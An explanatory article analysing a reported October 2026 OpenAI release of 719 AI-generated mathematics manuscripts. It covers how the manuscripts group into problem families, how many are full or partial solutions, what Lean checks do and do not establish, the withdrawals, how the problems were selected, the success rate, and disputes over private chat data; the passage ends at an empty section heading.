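# OpenAI's 719 mathematical results of October 2026: where the problems came from and which fields they cover

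## What OpenAI released on 6 October 2026

On Tuesday 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published 722 manuscripts written by one of its AI models on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has settled with a proof or a disproof. The model was not available to the public. A month earlier, it had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

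Early news reports gave a figure of 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI soon withdrew three, leaving 719. There are fewer problems than manuscripts. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that each family can hold a main finding together with supporting arguments or alternative proofs. Some families make progress on their problem without settling it. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* accurately describes 722 research papers with AI-created solutions to a range of problems, but a hurried reader could take this to mean 722 solutions.

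The manuscripts appeared in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They were posted at 6 p.m. Eastern time, according to a Scientific American passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). According to OpenAI's announcement of the same day, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the repository also holds computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on how many problems the model tried (about 4,000).

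OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, an analysis from four days later, very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself).

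The repository does not include the model, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten results that have reasoning summaries. For nearly all the families, readers have the finished argument but no record of how the model reached it. The manuscripts are not journal articles, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. When the company published a further batch on 26 October, its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described those manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Before the 6 October release, a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton advised OpenAI on publication. The group stressed that its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

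### The model

OpenAI did not name the model. The October announcement calls it only an "internal frontier model", with a link to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the 8 September page where the company first described it. OpenAI wrote there that it had been training the model since 28 August, was still training it, and found it significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. The October manuscripts may therefore come from a later stage of the model's training than the September proof.

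Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September announcement, describes a chart in which the new model passed up to about 48% of a selected set of open mathematics problems, nearly three times Astra's best. That rate doesn't measure how the model did on the 4,000 or so problems behind the October release.

OpenAI ran a group of about 10,000 agents at once for its earlier work on Navier–Stokes, but it typically used one agent for each October result. On 6 October the company said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date.

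### Open problems and what counts as solving one

Many open problems become known through the last pages of research papers, where authors write down what they could not prove. Others start as conjectures, which are statements proposed as probably true without a proof. If enough good mathematicians fail to prove a conjecture, it tends to be named, often after the person who proposed it.

People also publish collections of problems. The best-known modern list is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Each of them, including Navier–Stokes, carries a prize of $1 million, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts. A much longer list collects questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Its website has a page for each problem, where anyone can leave a comment. Problem 1102,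 which Erdős posed in 1981, is about sets of square-free integers, which have no repeated prime factor, such as 30 (2 × 3 × 5) but not 18 (2 × 3 × 3). According to Quanta Magazine, a mathematician named van Doorn left the first comment on that problem's page in October 2025 and posted progress towards an answer a few weeks later.

A problem can be "open" because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it, or because one person wrote it down and hardly anyone has tried since. A count of solved open problems gives both kinds the same weight.

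A small example helps show what it takes to solve one of these problems. In 1950, Edward Nelson asked for the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

The plane needs at least four colours, because using only three leads to a contradiction. The corners of a triangle with sides of length one all need different colours. Two such triangles joined along a side form a rhombus. With only three colours, the two far tips of the rhombus must have the same colour, because each has to differ from both of the corners in between. Two copies of the rhombus can be pinned together at one far tip and swung apart until their other far tips are exactly one unit from each other. Both of those tips must match the pinned one, so they have the same colour, but points one unit apart must have different colours.

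Seven colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. If regular hexagons slightly less than one unit across cover the plane, no two points within a hexagon are a full unit apart, and the seven colours can repeat in a pattern that keeps hexagons of the same colour more than one unit from each other.

For decades, mathematicians knew only that the answer was four, five, six or seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who did mathematics as a hobby, ruled out four by finding a set of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours.

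If somebody had conjectured that four colours suffice, de Grey's set of points would be a counterexample, an object that shows a general statement to be false, and would settle the conjecture. For Nelson's question, the same set is only a partial result, because it raises the lower bound from four to five but leaves the answer unknown. A full solution would need a colouring with some number of colours and a proof that one colour fewer never works. Whether a manuscript "solves" a problem can therefore depend on which statement is treated as the problem, and this matters a good deal for any tally of the October release.

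A disproof settles a conjecture as fully as a proof does. The official text of the Navier–Stokes problem makes this explicit by including two versions, A and B, in which the fluid's motion stays smooth, and two more, C and D, in which it can break down. OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to the two possibilities, and they proved C and D.

Some disproofs require infinitely many examples. Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. Because this is a claim about growth, disproving it takes an infinite sequence of ever larger arrangements of points, all with too many such pairs. OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof in May 2026, as noted in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*,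 which presented a smaller batch of results that August. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 families in the October release as counterexamples. Most of the others rest on general arguments.

OpenAI wrote that each of the ten August results "resolves or makes substantial progress on" its problem, and Slashdot summarised the October release in nearly the same words. "Substantial progress" covers partial results, such as a proof of a special case or an improved bound like de Grey's.

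A partial result can still be a major one. The best example in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has real part above 7/8. This left the hypothesis open, but Leech and colleagues explain that earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where zeros might lie, never a strip of fixed width. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026).

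### What a Lean check establishes

An ordinary mathematical proof mixes prose and formulas and leaves out some steps. The author writes "clearly" or "by a similar argument" and trusts an expert reader to fill the gap. The reader usually can, but sometimes the gap hides a mistake, which can be tiny even in a long argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge.

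Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean formalization contains the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof, all in code. It can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of standard definitions and thousands of proved theorems. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something already checked. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. This is why Scientific American, in the passage on Slashdot, called the results with a Lean check "all but certain to be correct".

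Lean's kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code correctly states the original problem. Somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation can be wrong even when every step of the proof is valid.

The colouring problem has a trap of this sort. A natural way to write a point of the plane in Lean is as a pair of real numbers, but Mathlib's default distance between such pairs is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Opposite corners of a unit square therefore count as one unit apart, while the ordinary distance between them is about 1.41. Nelson's question becomes easy with this default distance. The four corners of a unit square are all one unit from each other, so at least four colours are necessary. Four are also enough, because the plane can be cut into unit squares (each with its left and bottom edges but without the other two) and the squares coloured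 in a repeating two-by-two block of four colours. Two points at distance one differ by exactly one in some coordinate, so they lie in squares of different colours.

A Lean file could therefore contain a valid proof that the answer is four, and the kernel would accept it, but Nelson's question would still be unanswered. A person would have to read the statement and know which distance the code refers to in order to notice the mistake. Mathlib has a separate type for the plane with ordinary distance, and using it would have avoided the problem.

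The reading takes far less work than checking the proof, because a person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. The amount of work varies by problem. The formal statement of the zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues say leaves little room for rigging. If a problem involves objects that Mathlib lacks, whoever formalizes it must first write the definitions, and an error in any of them changes the theorem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

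At the time of release, Lean versions existed for 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Signal Desk. The company said it would add more as it obtained them. Anyone who wanted to check the proofs in the other manuscripts had to read them line by line.

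## What the number 719 counts

The number 719 counts manuscripts, or single papers. One could also count families of related papers, open problems, or full solutions.

In the October release, the four counts differ because some families contain more than one manuscript, some manuscripts address more than one problem, and some do not settle the problem they address.

### Manuscripts and families

OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts on 7 October, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The remaining 719 manuscripts still form 372 families, an average of about 1.9 per family.

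The average number of papers per family varies a good deal between fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an extract from the catalogue as of 7 October, posted on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 families of theoretical computer science (1.8 per family) and 50 papers in 37 families of combinatorics (1.4 per family). At least 24 of the combinatorics families must therefore consist of a single paper. A further selection of 26 families, from logic, quantum computing, probability and a few other fields, has 65 papers (2.5 per family).

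Family 102 is one of the larger ones. Its main paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many small constraints. Under the conjecture, it is computationally hard even to tell puzzles in which almost every constraint can be satisfied from those in which hardly any can. Other papers in the family show that good approximate answers to Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and Min-UnCut, three standard problems about networks, are hard to compute. Researchers already knew that results like these would follow from the Unique Games Conjecture, but the new papers prove them directly. The family adds at least four entries to a count of manuscripts, though it would probably add only one to a count of famous conjectures.

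Reports often count each family as one problem. Retraction Watch writes of 372 math problems, and so do Leech and colleagues. That figure is a much better estimate of the number of problems than 719, but it isn't exact, because some families cover more than one problem. Family 161 has counterexamples to two conjectures, Sidorenko's conjecture and the forcing conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 prominent families, describes family 087 as covering both the symmetric and the general version of Mahler's conjecture. Other problems are split between families. Erdős asked how few different distances a set of n points can have, and the release deals with the plane in family 167 and with higher dimensions in family 166.

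The catalogue numbers don't give the total either. They go up to at least 376, so at least four of them aren't assigned to any family. Two of these are probably 123 and 163, because the lists for computer science and combinatorics skip them.

### Full solutions and partial results

Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They attribute both figures to OpenAI, so these are the company's own claims, not an outside assessment. Xie notes that none of the manuscripts had gone through peer review in October.

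Of the 372 families, 63% is about 234 and 27% is about 100. Because the percentages are rounded, the exact counts could be anywhere from 233 to 236 and from 99 to 102, respectively. The percentages don't apply to manuscripts because families differ in size, so 63% of 719 (453) can't be taken as the number of manuscripts with a full solution.

The two groups leave out between 34 and 40 families, about a tenth of the total. These are most likely improved bounds, which usually aren't special cases of a problem and can leave the original question open. The catalogue has a number of such bounds. Family 107 shows that matrix multiplication has exponent at most 9/4, meaning roughly that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes no more than about $n^{9/4}$ arithmetic steps. It doesn't settle the big question of whether the exponent is 2. Family 138 gives a faster algorithm for Subset Sum, the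 problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given target. The algorithm takes on the order of $2^{0.49n}$ steps for a list of n numbers, and somebody may well find a faster one.

Sorting the families into full and partial solutions takes some judgement. Family 158, which has a Lean formalization, improves on de Grey's result by proving that five colours are not enough for Nelson's colouring problem. This is a full solution if the problem is whether five colours are enough, but only a partial result on Nelson's own question, because the answer could still be six or seven.

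A manuscript's title is not always a good guide to what it settles. Xie found several titles that leave out restrictions in the theorem. One is "Beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits" (family 112), which is about how many logic gates a circuit needs if it has only three layers of them. For a function with n inputs, the older lower bounds had the form $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for some constant c. The paper proves a lower bound of $2^{\omega(\sqrt{n})}$, where the exponent eventually exceeds every constant multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. It does not prove an exponent of $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, which someone who reads only the title might expect.

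The gain over the older bounds is very small. Xie describes its growth as "inverse-tower". This is like the growth in the number of 2s that a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) needs to reach n. When n has 19,000 digits, that number is five. The family therefore settles whether anyone can beat $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for every c, but makes hardly any progress towards the much larger bounds researchers want.

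Sometimes a family's full solution and its Lean formalization prove different statements. Family 266 concerns mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of quantum measurements where a definite result in one makes every result in the others equally likely. The main result is that dimension six allows exactly three such bases. Its proof relies on a computer calculation with rounded decimal numbers and has no Lean version. The family's Lean formalization proves only that there are at most five, so a reader who accepts only Lean proofs would count this as a partial solution rather than a full one.

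The 78 families with counterexamples are 21% of the total. This share overlaps with the 63% and the 27% and shouldn't be added to them, because it is based on how the model got a result rather than how much of the problem the result settles.

Most counterexamples to a general conjecture settle it, but some settle only part of the question. Borsuk's conjecture was that any bounded set in n-dimensional space can be cut into n + 1 pieces, each with a smaller diameter than the whole. Mathematicians had known since 1993 that this fails in some very high dimensions, but they did not know the lowest dimension in which it fails. Family 156 contains a set in dimension nine that needs at least 11 pieces, one more than the conjecture allows. This result leaves dimensions four to eight open.

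Counting counterexamples by title would miss some. Family 157, titled "Graph coloring, clique minors, and Colin de Verdière invariants", includes a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, which is one of the best-known conjectures about graph colouring. It also includes a Lean formalization of the counterexample.

### The withdrawals and revisions of 7 October

All three withdrawn manuscripts dealt with cases of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem about which features of a geometric shape come from polynomial equations. Family 032, which is on the same subject, shows that withdrawing manuscripts from a release doesn't always remove a family.

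The mistake was a wrong sign in one of the arguments in the manuscript "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), a French news report. A wrong sign can break a proof because many proofs need two terms to cancel, and if the terms have the same sign, they add up instead.

Two other manuscripts, on Kuga–Satake correspondences and on products of K3 surfaces, reused a construction from the eightfolds manuscript. Retraction Watch reports that the sign error also invalidated this construction, which left both without a proof. OpenAI withdrew all three manuscripts and attached an explanation of the gap to each. The statements could still be true, but the release no longer contains proofs of them.

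The main result of family 032, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, still stands. These varieties are shapes with an unusually large amount of symmetry. The proof does not cite the eightfolds manuscript, and Xie found that the other papers in the family use the main result but contribute nothing to its proof. An error in the main paper could therefore invalidate the others, but errors in those papers would not affect the main result.

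No Lean version of the main result exists. Xie lists a few steps that readers should check especially carefully. Some of them need consistent sign conventions, which is a little worrying given what happened to the eightfolds manuscript.

Family 032 could also count as one full solution, one partial result or several solved problems, depending on the unit chosen. Its main paper fully solves the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, but this is only a partial result on the Hodge conjecture itself. Together with earlier work by James Milne, the paper also implies the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields, a case of another famous problem.

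Errors can also spread from one family to another. Family 004 answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other manuscripts in the release, one about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture at the prime 2 and the other about elliptic curves. If either manuscript failed, Family 004's result would be unproved until someone repaired the argument. Neither Family 004 nor the Fontaine–Mazur result has a Lean version. The roughly 234 full solutions are therefore not all independent, and a single mistake could lower that number by more than one.

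On the same day as the withdrawals, OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected theorem statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The 14 manuscripts are still in the release, so they are part of the 719.

These changes vary a lot in importance. A new citation doesn't affect the mathematics, and a repaired proof leaves the theorem unchanged if the repair works. A corrected statement can matter more because the new theorem may be weaker, which could turn a full solution into a partial result without changing the number of manuscripts.

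Withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. Actu Alt Plus found that ten of the 17 belong to two groups of results, on Kähler minimal models and on Lipschitz heights. The three withdrawn manuscripts are about other subjects, so all ten must be revisions. Revisions would be expected to cluster like this if related manuscripts share definitions and arguments, as the three withdrawn ones did.

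OpenAI changed 2.4% of the manuscripts within about a day of the release. The true share with some mistake is probably higher, because nobody can read hundreds of technical papers that fast. The proof about the zeta function alone takes up 199 pages. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal for research at the frontier of mathematics, and most repairs don't change the main theorem.

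### Changes after 7 October

The figure of 719 describes the release after the changes of 7 October. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues still reported 372 problems, three withdrawals and 14 repairs. Xie's survey, which covers the formalizations as of 11 October, also uses a figure of 372 families.

The number could fall again. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it, 金融界 reports. OpenAI also set up a protocol for revisions in the repository. Further repairs and new Lean formalizations would not change the number of manuscripts, though the formalizations would raise the share of checked results.

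On 26 October OpenAI announced three further discoveries, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. They came out separately and are not part of the 719.

Later checks suggest that OpenAI's papers would need more revisions after the 14 made on 7 October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) reports that a proof-checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

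Some of the eleven preprints may belong to the October release, which also covers two of their subjects, the Kakeya problem in dimension four and unit distances in the plane, but OpenAI has published on both subjects at other times too. The eleven are too few and too prominent to give an error rate for all 719. They show that a paper can contain a real mistake and still have the right main result, so a high number of revisions doesn't necessarily mean that many solutions were lost.

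### "719 open problems solved"

The claim that OpenAI solved 719 problems comes from reading a count of papers as a count of problems. OpenAI's announcement of 6 October describes "a broad range of new mathematical results" and gives no number of solved problems.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI's release consisted of 719 manuscripts in 372 families. OpenAI claims a full solution for about 234 of these families, or about 63%. "719 open problems solved" is therefore too high by a factor of about three. "372 open problems solved" is also too high, since it includes special cases and other partial results.

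The mistake also distorts comparisons. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* stated that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The comparable October figure is 234, the number of resolved problems, so the total had roughly doubled in 15 days. Using 719 instead would suggest that it had grown about sevenfold. The doubling is approximate because "more than 100" is a minimum and OpenAI may not have applied the same standard both times.

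The success rate also depends on what is counted. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 372 families come to about 9% of that number, and the full solutions to about 6%. The 18% obtained by dividing 719 by 4,000 is not a success rate, because it counts a problem twice if the model wrote two papers about it.

Lean checks cover 42% of the 719 manuscripts. Applying that percentage to the 234 full solutions gives about 98 problems with a checked solution, but this is a guess because formalizations can be spread unevenly across families. A family with five manuscripts can have five formalizations, or one for a minor companion paper and none for its main theorem.

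## How OpenAI chose the problems

OpenAI originally posed the roughly 4,000 problems to test the model. Companies measure a model's mathematical ability with fixed sets of questions, but once a model answers nearly all of a set, the score no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI's existing mathematical tests had reached this point, so the company extended its evaluation to unsolved problems. It then published the results it judged significant.

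Open problems have two advantages as test questions. A model can't reproduce a complete solution it saw in training, because none exists, and solving one shows directly that the model can extend a research field. Adamczewski and Bloom give both reasons in *FrontierMath Erdős* for building their own test of 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems. However, open problems have no answer key, so somebody has to check each proof.

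OpenAI therefore selected twice, first when it decided which problems to pose and again when it decided which results to publish. A tester mostly wants many varied problems and can tolerate dull ones, but someone choosing what to publish leaves the dull ones out. The second selection is the main reason the figure of 4,000 is hard to interpret.

### Where the 4,000 problems came from

OpenAI has not disclosed where it got the problems. Its announcement does not explain how the company collected them, and The Express Tribune and TechSpot both report the figure of 4,000 without saying where the problems came from. OpenAI could have taken them from research papers, published lists, its own staff, outside mathematicians or the model itself, and it may well have combined several of these.

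Many of the published results answer questions on well-known lists. But OpenAI picked these results for their significance, so famous problems are probably much more common among them than among the other 3,600 or so.

At least five in six of the 4,000 problems OpenAI posed must have come from somewhere other than the Erdős problems website. The site had 652 open problems when Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, chose problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Even if OpenAI had posed all 652, they would make up only about 16% of the 4,000.

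Picking this many problems by hand would also take a long time. Other researchers have automated part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe OEIS Open, a benchmark for which a program translated 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences into Lean. They say the mathematical significance of those conjectures is uncertain. OpenAI may have had a model search papers for open questions in a similar way, but this is a guess.

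OpenAI has said a little more about how it chose earlier problems. One of the researchers behind its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture said that the team hadn't really chosen that problem. They wanted to find the upper limit of the model's ability, so they ran it on a selected subset of the Erdős problems. OpenAI said the problems behind its ten August results had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Outsiders can check that claim against the literature. OpenAI's October announcement contains no comparable rule.

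Some test makers publish much more about how they chose their problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems for the research group's benchmark of open problems, and an editorial board then reviewed them for notability. The lowest grade it accepted was "Moderately Interesting". Bloom set a higher bar for his 68 conjectures, requiring that a human proof or disproof of any of them would lead to a paper in a high-level journal. He called the choice personal and subjective, and pointed out that seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of his.

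The sources matter because open problems vary widely in difficulty. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular. Straightforward changes to well-known techniques solved them. Others, including the unit-distance conjecture, were famous and had been the subject of many papers. A model would do far better on 4,000 forgotten questions than on 4,000 that specialists had tried to solve for decades. Leech and colleagues call the posed problems "major", but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the list.

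### Why 9.3% is not a success rate

A success rate would divide the number of posed problems that the model solved by the 4,000 posed. The count of 372 families overcounts the solved problems in some ways and undercounts them in others, so 372 divided by 4,000, or 9.3%, is not a success rate.

Including partial results makes the success rate too high. Counting only full solutions gives about 6%, but that figure also depends on how OpenAI worded the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted every task to be a statement that a model could prove or disprove, so they split Nelson's colouring problem into three conjectures, one each for the answers five, six and seven. Under this split, Family 158, which rules out five, would count as one complete success out of three.

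An older experiment shows how much a count can depend on whether it covers formal statements or problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching program on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in a public collection, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom found that those nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the program had unambiguously resolved four. Whether it had resolved another depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and two are still open because the program settled only some parts or a variant. Others could make these corrections because Tsoukalas and colleagues had a complete list of what they attempted. Readers can examine the published families in the October release in this way, but not the other posed problems.

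OpenAI's second selection makes 372 too low. If the model solved a posed problem but OpenAI judged the result minor, the problem stayed in the 4,000 and OpenAI left the solution out of the release, so readers can't distinguish it from a problem the model failed to solve.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose the model solved 372 of 1,000 significant problems and 1,428 of 3,000 minor ones, counting each family as one solved problem. OpenAI would publish only the 372 significant results, and dividing these by all 4,000 posed problems would give 9.3%. The model would have solved 37% of the significant problems and 45% of the total. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the release. If the model solved nothing that OpenAI left out, the true rate is no higher than about 9%. The published figures therefore imply a rate of at least roughly 6% but place almost no upper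 limit on it.

Bloom also discarded minor problems, but he did so before any model had tried them. They therefore count as neither attempts nor successes, and a score on his 68 conjectures is still a success rate. OpenAI filtered after the attempts and removed only successes.

There is also the question of how often the model tried. OpenAI's statement about single prompts and single agents describes the successful runs and leaves open how many runs came before them. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

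$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 5$, the chance of solving a problem at least once is about 9.6%. A model that solves 9% of problems on the first attempt is considerably better than one that needs five attempts to reach that rate, but both would produce releases of about the same size.

A success rate for OpenAI's standard procedure would have to leave at least one result, the zeta-function proof, out of the successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI stated in the repository that this proof did not come from the standard procedure. They take this to mean that it needed far more computing power than the average result.

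### The earlier figure of 45%

Leech and colleagues compare the October rate unfavourably with a 45% rate "from their earlier announcement". They don't explain what the 45% measured, and link only to a social media post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. The figure may come from OpenAI's September page on Navier–Stokes, which includes a chart showing a 48% pass rate. The two numbers are close enough that they may describe the same test, perhaps at different settings.

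If the two figures do describe the same test, the fall from 45% to 9% is not evidence that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was inflated. The September figure is the pass rate on a set that OpenAI had selected, and the October figure is the number of published families as a share of a much larger set. OpenAI may have selected the September problems for their clear statements and easily checked answers, while the 4,000 may have included many vague or hopeless problems. The computing power used per problem may also have differed.

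The model could have done equally well both times. A 45% rate on 4,000 problems would mean 1,800 solved problems, as in the invented example above, and OpenAI would then have left out nearly four solutions for every family it published. That seems like a lot, and harder problems seem a more likely explanation for most of the gap. But the two percentages can't be compared until OpenAI says how many solutions it left out, which only it knows.

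### Tao's objection about missing failures

Mathematicians were already complaining before October that AI successes were announced without the number of problems attempted. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised the point in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the main conference of the field. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They compare announced solutions to a numerator without a denominator. Ten solved problems are very impressive if the model tried twelve, but if it tried ten thousand, they may reflect the patience of the people running it more than the model's ability.

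The same objection applied to the August batch. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI had put the cost of each solution below $2,000 but had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. On 2 September the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, and calculated a success rate of about 2%, which is unreliable because it rests on that rumour.

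The October figure of 4,000 is an improvement, because it comes from OpenAI and shows that the published results were a small part of what the company attempted. It answers perhaps half of Tao's objection, since it gives the number of problems attempted but not the number solved. For more than 3,600 problems, a reader can't tell whether the model found nothing, produced an incorrect proof, or solved the problem in a way that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

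Tao also objected that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power behind their results. OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro covers only the results, not the failures. If every posed problem had taken a single three-hour run, the total would have been about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family. Unsuccessful runs may well last longer, since a model can stop when it has a proof.

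*FrontierMath Erdős* fixed its problems in advance, published them, and gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It reported failures as well as successes. GPT‑6 Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models scored zero. These scores can't be compared with the October figures, because Bloom chose especially hard problems and a correct proof earned credit only if the model wrote it in Lean.

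With a full list of the 4,000 posed problems and their outcomes, mathematicians could calculate separate success rates for combinatorics and geometry, or for problems from the 1950s and problems from last year's papers. They could also find duplicates and problems already solved in overlooked articles. Checking for earlier solutions relates to another of Tao's complaints, that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature. Specialists would also learn which problems the model failed to solve, though failure after three hours is weak evidence that a problem is hard.

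Other companies could also run their models on the same list. The solved problems would be less useful, because later models may have been trained on the October manuscripts, but the unsolved ones would still make a good test. OpenAI would need to state whether it had fixed the list before it began. If it kept adding problems like those the model was solving, or dropped ones that were going badly, the success rate would be too high even if it disclosed every outcome.

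### Disputes over private chats

Mathematicians increasingly use OpenAI's products to work on unpublished ideas, and some worry that the company's models learn from those conversations. Two mathematicians raised this concern in September, before the October release.

One was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on fluid equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Scientific American, both used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project and thought their prompts were private. When OpenAI turned out to have a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Buckmaster questioned whether the company had followed a direction it learned about from their work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that he also raised the possibility that private Codex material had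 played a part.

Buckmaster was suspicious because he heard on 3 September that OpenAI was using a "forced" approach, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official Navier–Stokes problem has versions that include such a force. He called the word "a bright red flag". In a public statement quoted by Live Science, he wrote that he knew of almost nobody else working along these lines.

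In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. Axios notes that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

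The qualification matters more in mathematics than it might elsewhere, because de-identifying a conversation removes names and other personal details but leaves any proof strategy in it just as useful.

OpenAI's representatives gave somewhat different accounts of how similar the two proofs were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in a totally different way. But the magazine found that OpenAI's solution of the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to the pair's.

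Smithsonian Magazine reports that Buckmaster credits much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The model may have learned the technique from that work, so the similar method doesn't prove that anything leaked from the chats. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the training data to check.

OpenAI acknowledges that it began work on the problem on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Axios reports that, according to the rumour, two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that OpenAI then set its new model to work on the remaining ones. News that a problem has been solved is useful even without any hint of the method, because it shows where a large amount of computing power might produce a result. A rumour about one problem would have mattered far less in October, when OpenAI posed thousands of problems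 and typically used a single agent for each result.

The mathematician Andreas Thom made the second complaint in a series of Mastodon posts a few days after Buckmaster's. He raised concerns about conversations that he and his colleagues had had with ChatGPT. According to a summary on the news site Ainauten, he accused OpenAI of "dishonest" behaviour and of not being transparent about where its training data came from.

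Neither complaint is about a manuscript in the October release. But the October results came from the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof, so OpenAI's qualification about de-identified data also applies to them. A published source for each posed problem would show whether the question was already public, but tracing where the model got the idea for a proof would require access to the training data.

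## Which known problem lists the results touch

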